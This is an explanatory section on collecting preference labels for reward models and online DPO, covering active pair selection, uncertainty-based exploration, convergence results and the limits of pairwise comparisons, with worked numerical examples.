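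The simulated annotators also judged the final policies, so the results may not carry over fully to human preferences, as in other gold-model experiments. Real annotators may also disagree or lose concentration in ways that the simulator's random choices don't reproduce. Of the experiments in this section, only the 2019 comparison by Ziegler and colleagues used people to test whether continuing to collect labels helps.

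### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer who pays for each label will want to label informative pairs. One simple method is to choose pairs where the reward model gives each response a close to 50% chance of being preferred. But a reward model can predict 50% either because the responses are equally good or because its training data included too little like them.

Comparing several reward models' predictions can show whether a human label would help determine which model is right. If two models both give the left response a 50% chance of winning, the annotator's choice can't favor either model. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the choice provides 0.53 bits of information about which model is right, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

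Asghari and colleagues use this idea in information-directed exploration. They attach 100 small networks to the reward model and sample 16 responses to each prompt from the policy. The algorithm then selects the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most. One example prompt was to classify a passage about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral," which are different answers.

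Other attempts at choosing queries had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Singhal and colleagues selected pairs with close scores, which generally worked about as well as random selection but worse on Contrastive Distillation. Asghari and colleagues used many more networks and a much larger language model, but it isn't clear which difference explains their success.

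As with pessimistic ensembles, an error that all the models share causes no disagreement, so the algorithm won't prioritize pairs that would expose it. Random pairs from the current policy would often include the overrated response, because the policy has learned to write it. A developer could therefore reserve some of the labeling budget for random pairs, though many of those labels would go to responses the reward model already scores accurately.

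### Why new labels can become more informative

Theory suggests that each batch of fresh labels both adds data and can improve the choice of responses to compare in the next batch. Xiong and colleagues study this with a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the response, so a comparison gives information only about features on which the two responses differ.

Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses. The uncertainty about a new comparison is

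$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where the sum is over the labeled pairs and $\lambda$ is a small regularization constant. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and all 99 labeled pairs differ by one unit in the first feature only. The uncertainty is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in the second feature. A further label on the first kind of pair barely changes anything, while one label on the second kind reduces its uncertainty to 0.71.

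Xiong and colleagues propose two ways to collect the comparisons. In the first, annotators compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's, provided the old data are varied enough. As the current policy approaches the best one, these pairs increasingly show how the best policy differs from the reference policy, which is what the reward model needs to learn.

If the old data aren't varied enough, a second policy generates responses whose comparison with the current policy's would be most uncertain, without moving too far from that policy. The number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best result then grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, even if the old data cover the best responses poorly. Nobody can calculate the uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so developers have to approximate it, for example with ensembles.

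*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberate exploration isn't always necessary. In its version of online DPO, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, the labels follow people's true preferences, and the policy trains on that batch. The loss uses the original reference policy throughout.

Their policies have a limited mathematical form, with a vector of adjustable numbers. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current vector and the best one after $k$ batches. Leaving out constants and the number of dimensions, a batch of $n$ labels reduces the distance according to

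$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $C$ is a coverage factor that is large when the current policy rarely writes the responses that matter. The improvement comes from two effects: new labels bring the policy closer to the best one, and a closer policy makes the next labels more informative.

To illustrate, suppose $C(r) = e^r$, the policy starts at a distance of 8, and each batch has 1,000 labels.

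| Batch | Coverage factor when labeling begins | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.03 |

If the starting policy wrote all 3,000 pairs, the coverage factor would stay at 2,981 and the distance would be about 1. Matching the third batch's distance would then take about 2.8 million labels. Real training won't follow these numbers, but they show how three small batches could reduce the distance far more than one large batch of the same total size.

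In the theorem, the number of labels any offline method needs grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the starting policy's coverage factor. Online labeling needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the initial distance. Greater precision still requires more labels, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term. The batches also have to be large enough for the process to begin, because if the starting policy almost never writes a useful response, the first batch may contain nothing to learn from.

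Kim and colleagues also find a way to get informative labels besides using recent responses. If half of each batch comes from a distribution designed in advance to cover all the features, two batches are enough and the guarantee no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Calculating that distribution means solving a separate problem over the possible responses to every prompt, so it isn't practical for language models. The result does show that what matters in the theory is how informative the pairs are, and sampling from the current policy is a simple way to make them more informative.

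The guarantee for online DPO depends on correct labels in every batch. Kim and colleagues point out that with a flawed labeler, the policy will converge to the labeler's preferences instead. If a frozen reward model gives wrong scores, training would therefore converge just as quickly to the wrong policy.

### What more comparisons can't correct

People can also be flawed labelers. The summarization policy of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, and these made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They had an even stronger liking for a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences.

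Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers found only supported claims in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But they suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick test of accuracy and paid less attention to other qualities. Fresh labels couldn't correct this, because they came from annotators with the same habit. The speed of continuous labeling also made the problem harder to detect.

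Comparisons also don't record how much better the winning response was. Suppose a model can answer boldly or cautiously but can't predict which style suits a given prompt. A bold answer is worth 1 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while a cautious answer is always worth 0.9. Annotators who never make mistakes will prefer the bold answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices gives the bold answer the higher score, and training with a small $\beta$ makes the policy almost always bold. Its answers are worth about 0.6 on average, while a cautious policy's would be worth 0.9.

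More labels would only measure the bold answer's 60% win rate more precisely. Less consistent annotators could help. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose the bold answer 52% of the time where it is slightly better and 29% of the time where it is much worse. It would then win only 43% of all comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score the cautious answer higher. But a developer can't rely on annotators to make mistakes in this pattern. Asking them to rate each answer would show more directly how much better or worse one is than the other, though Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent numerical ratings.
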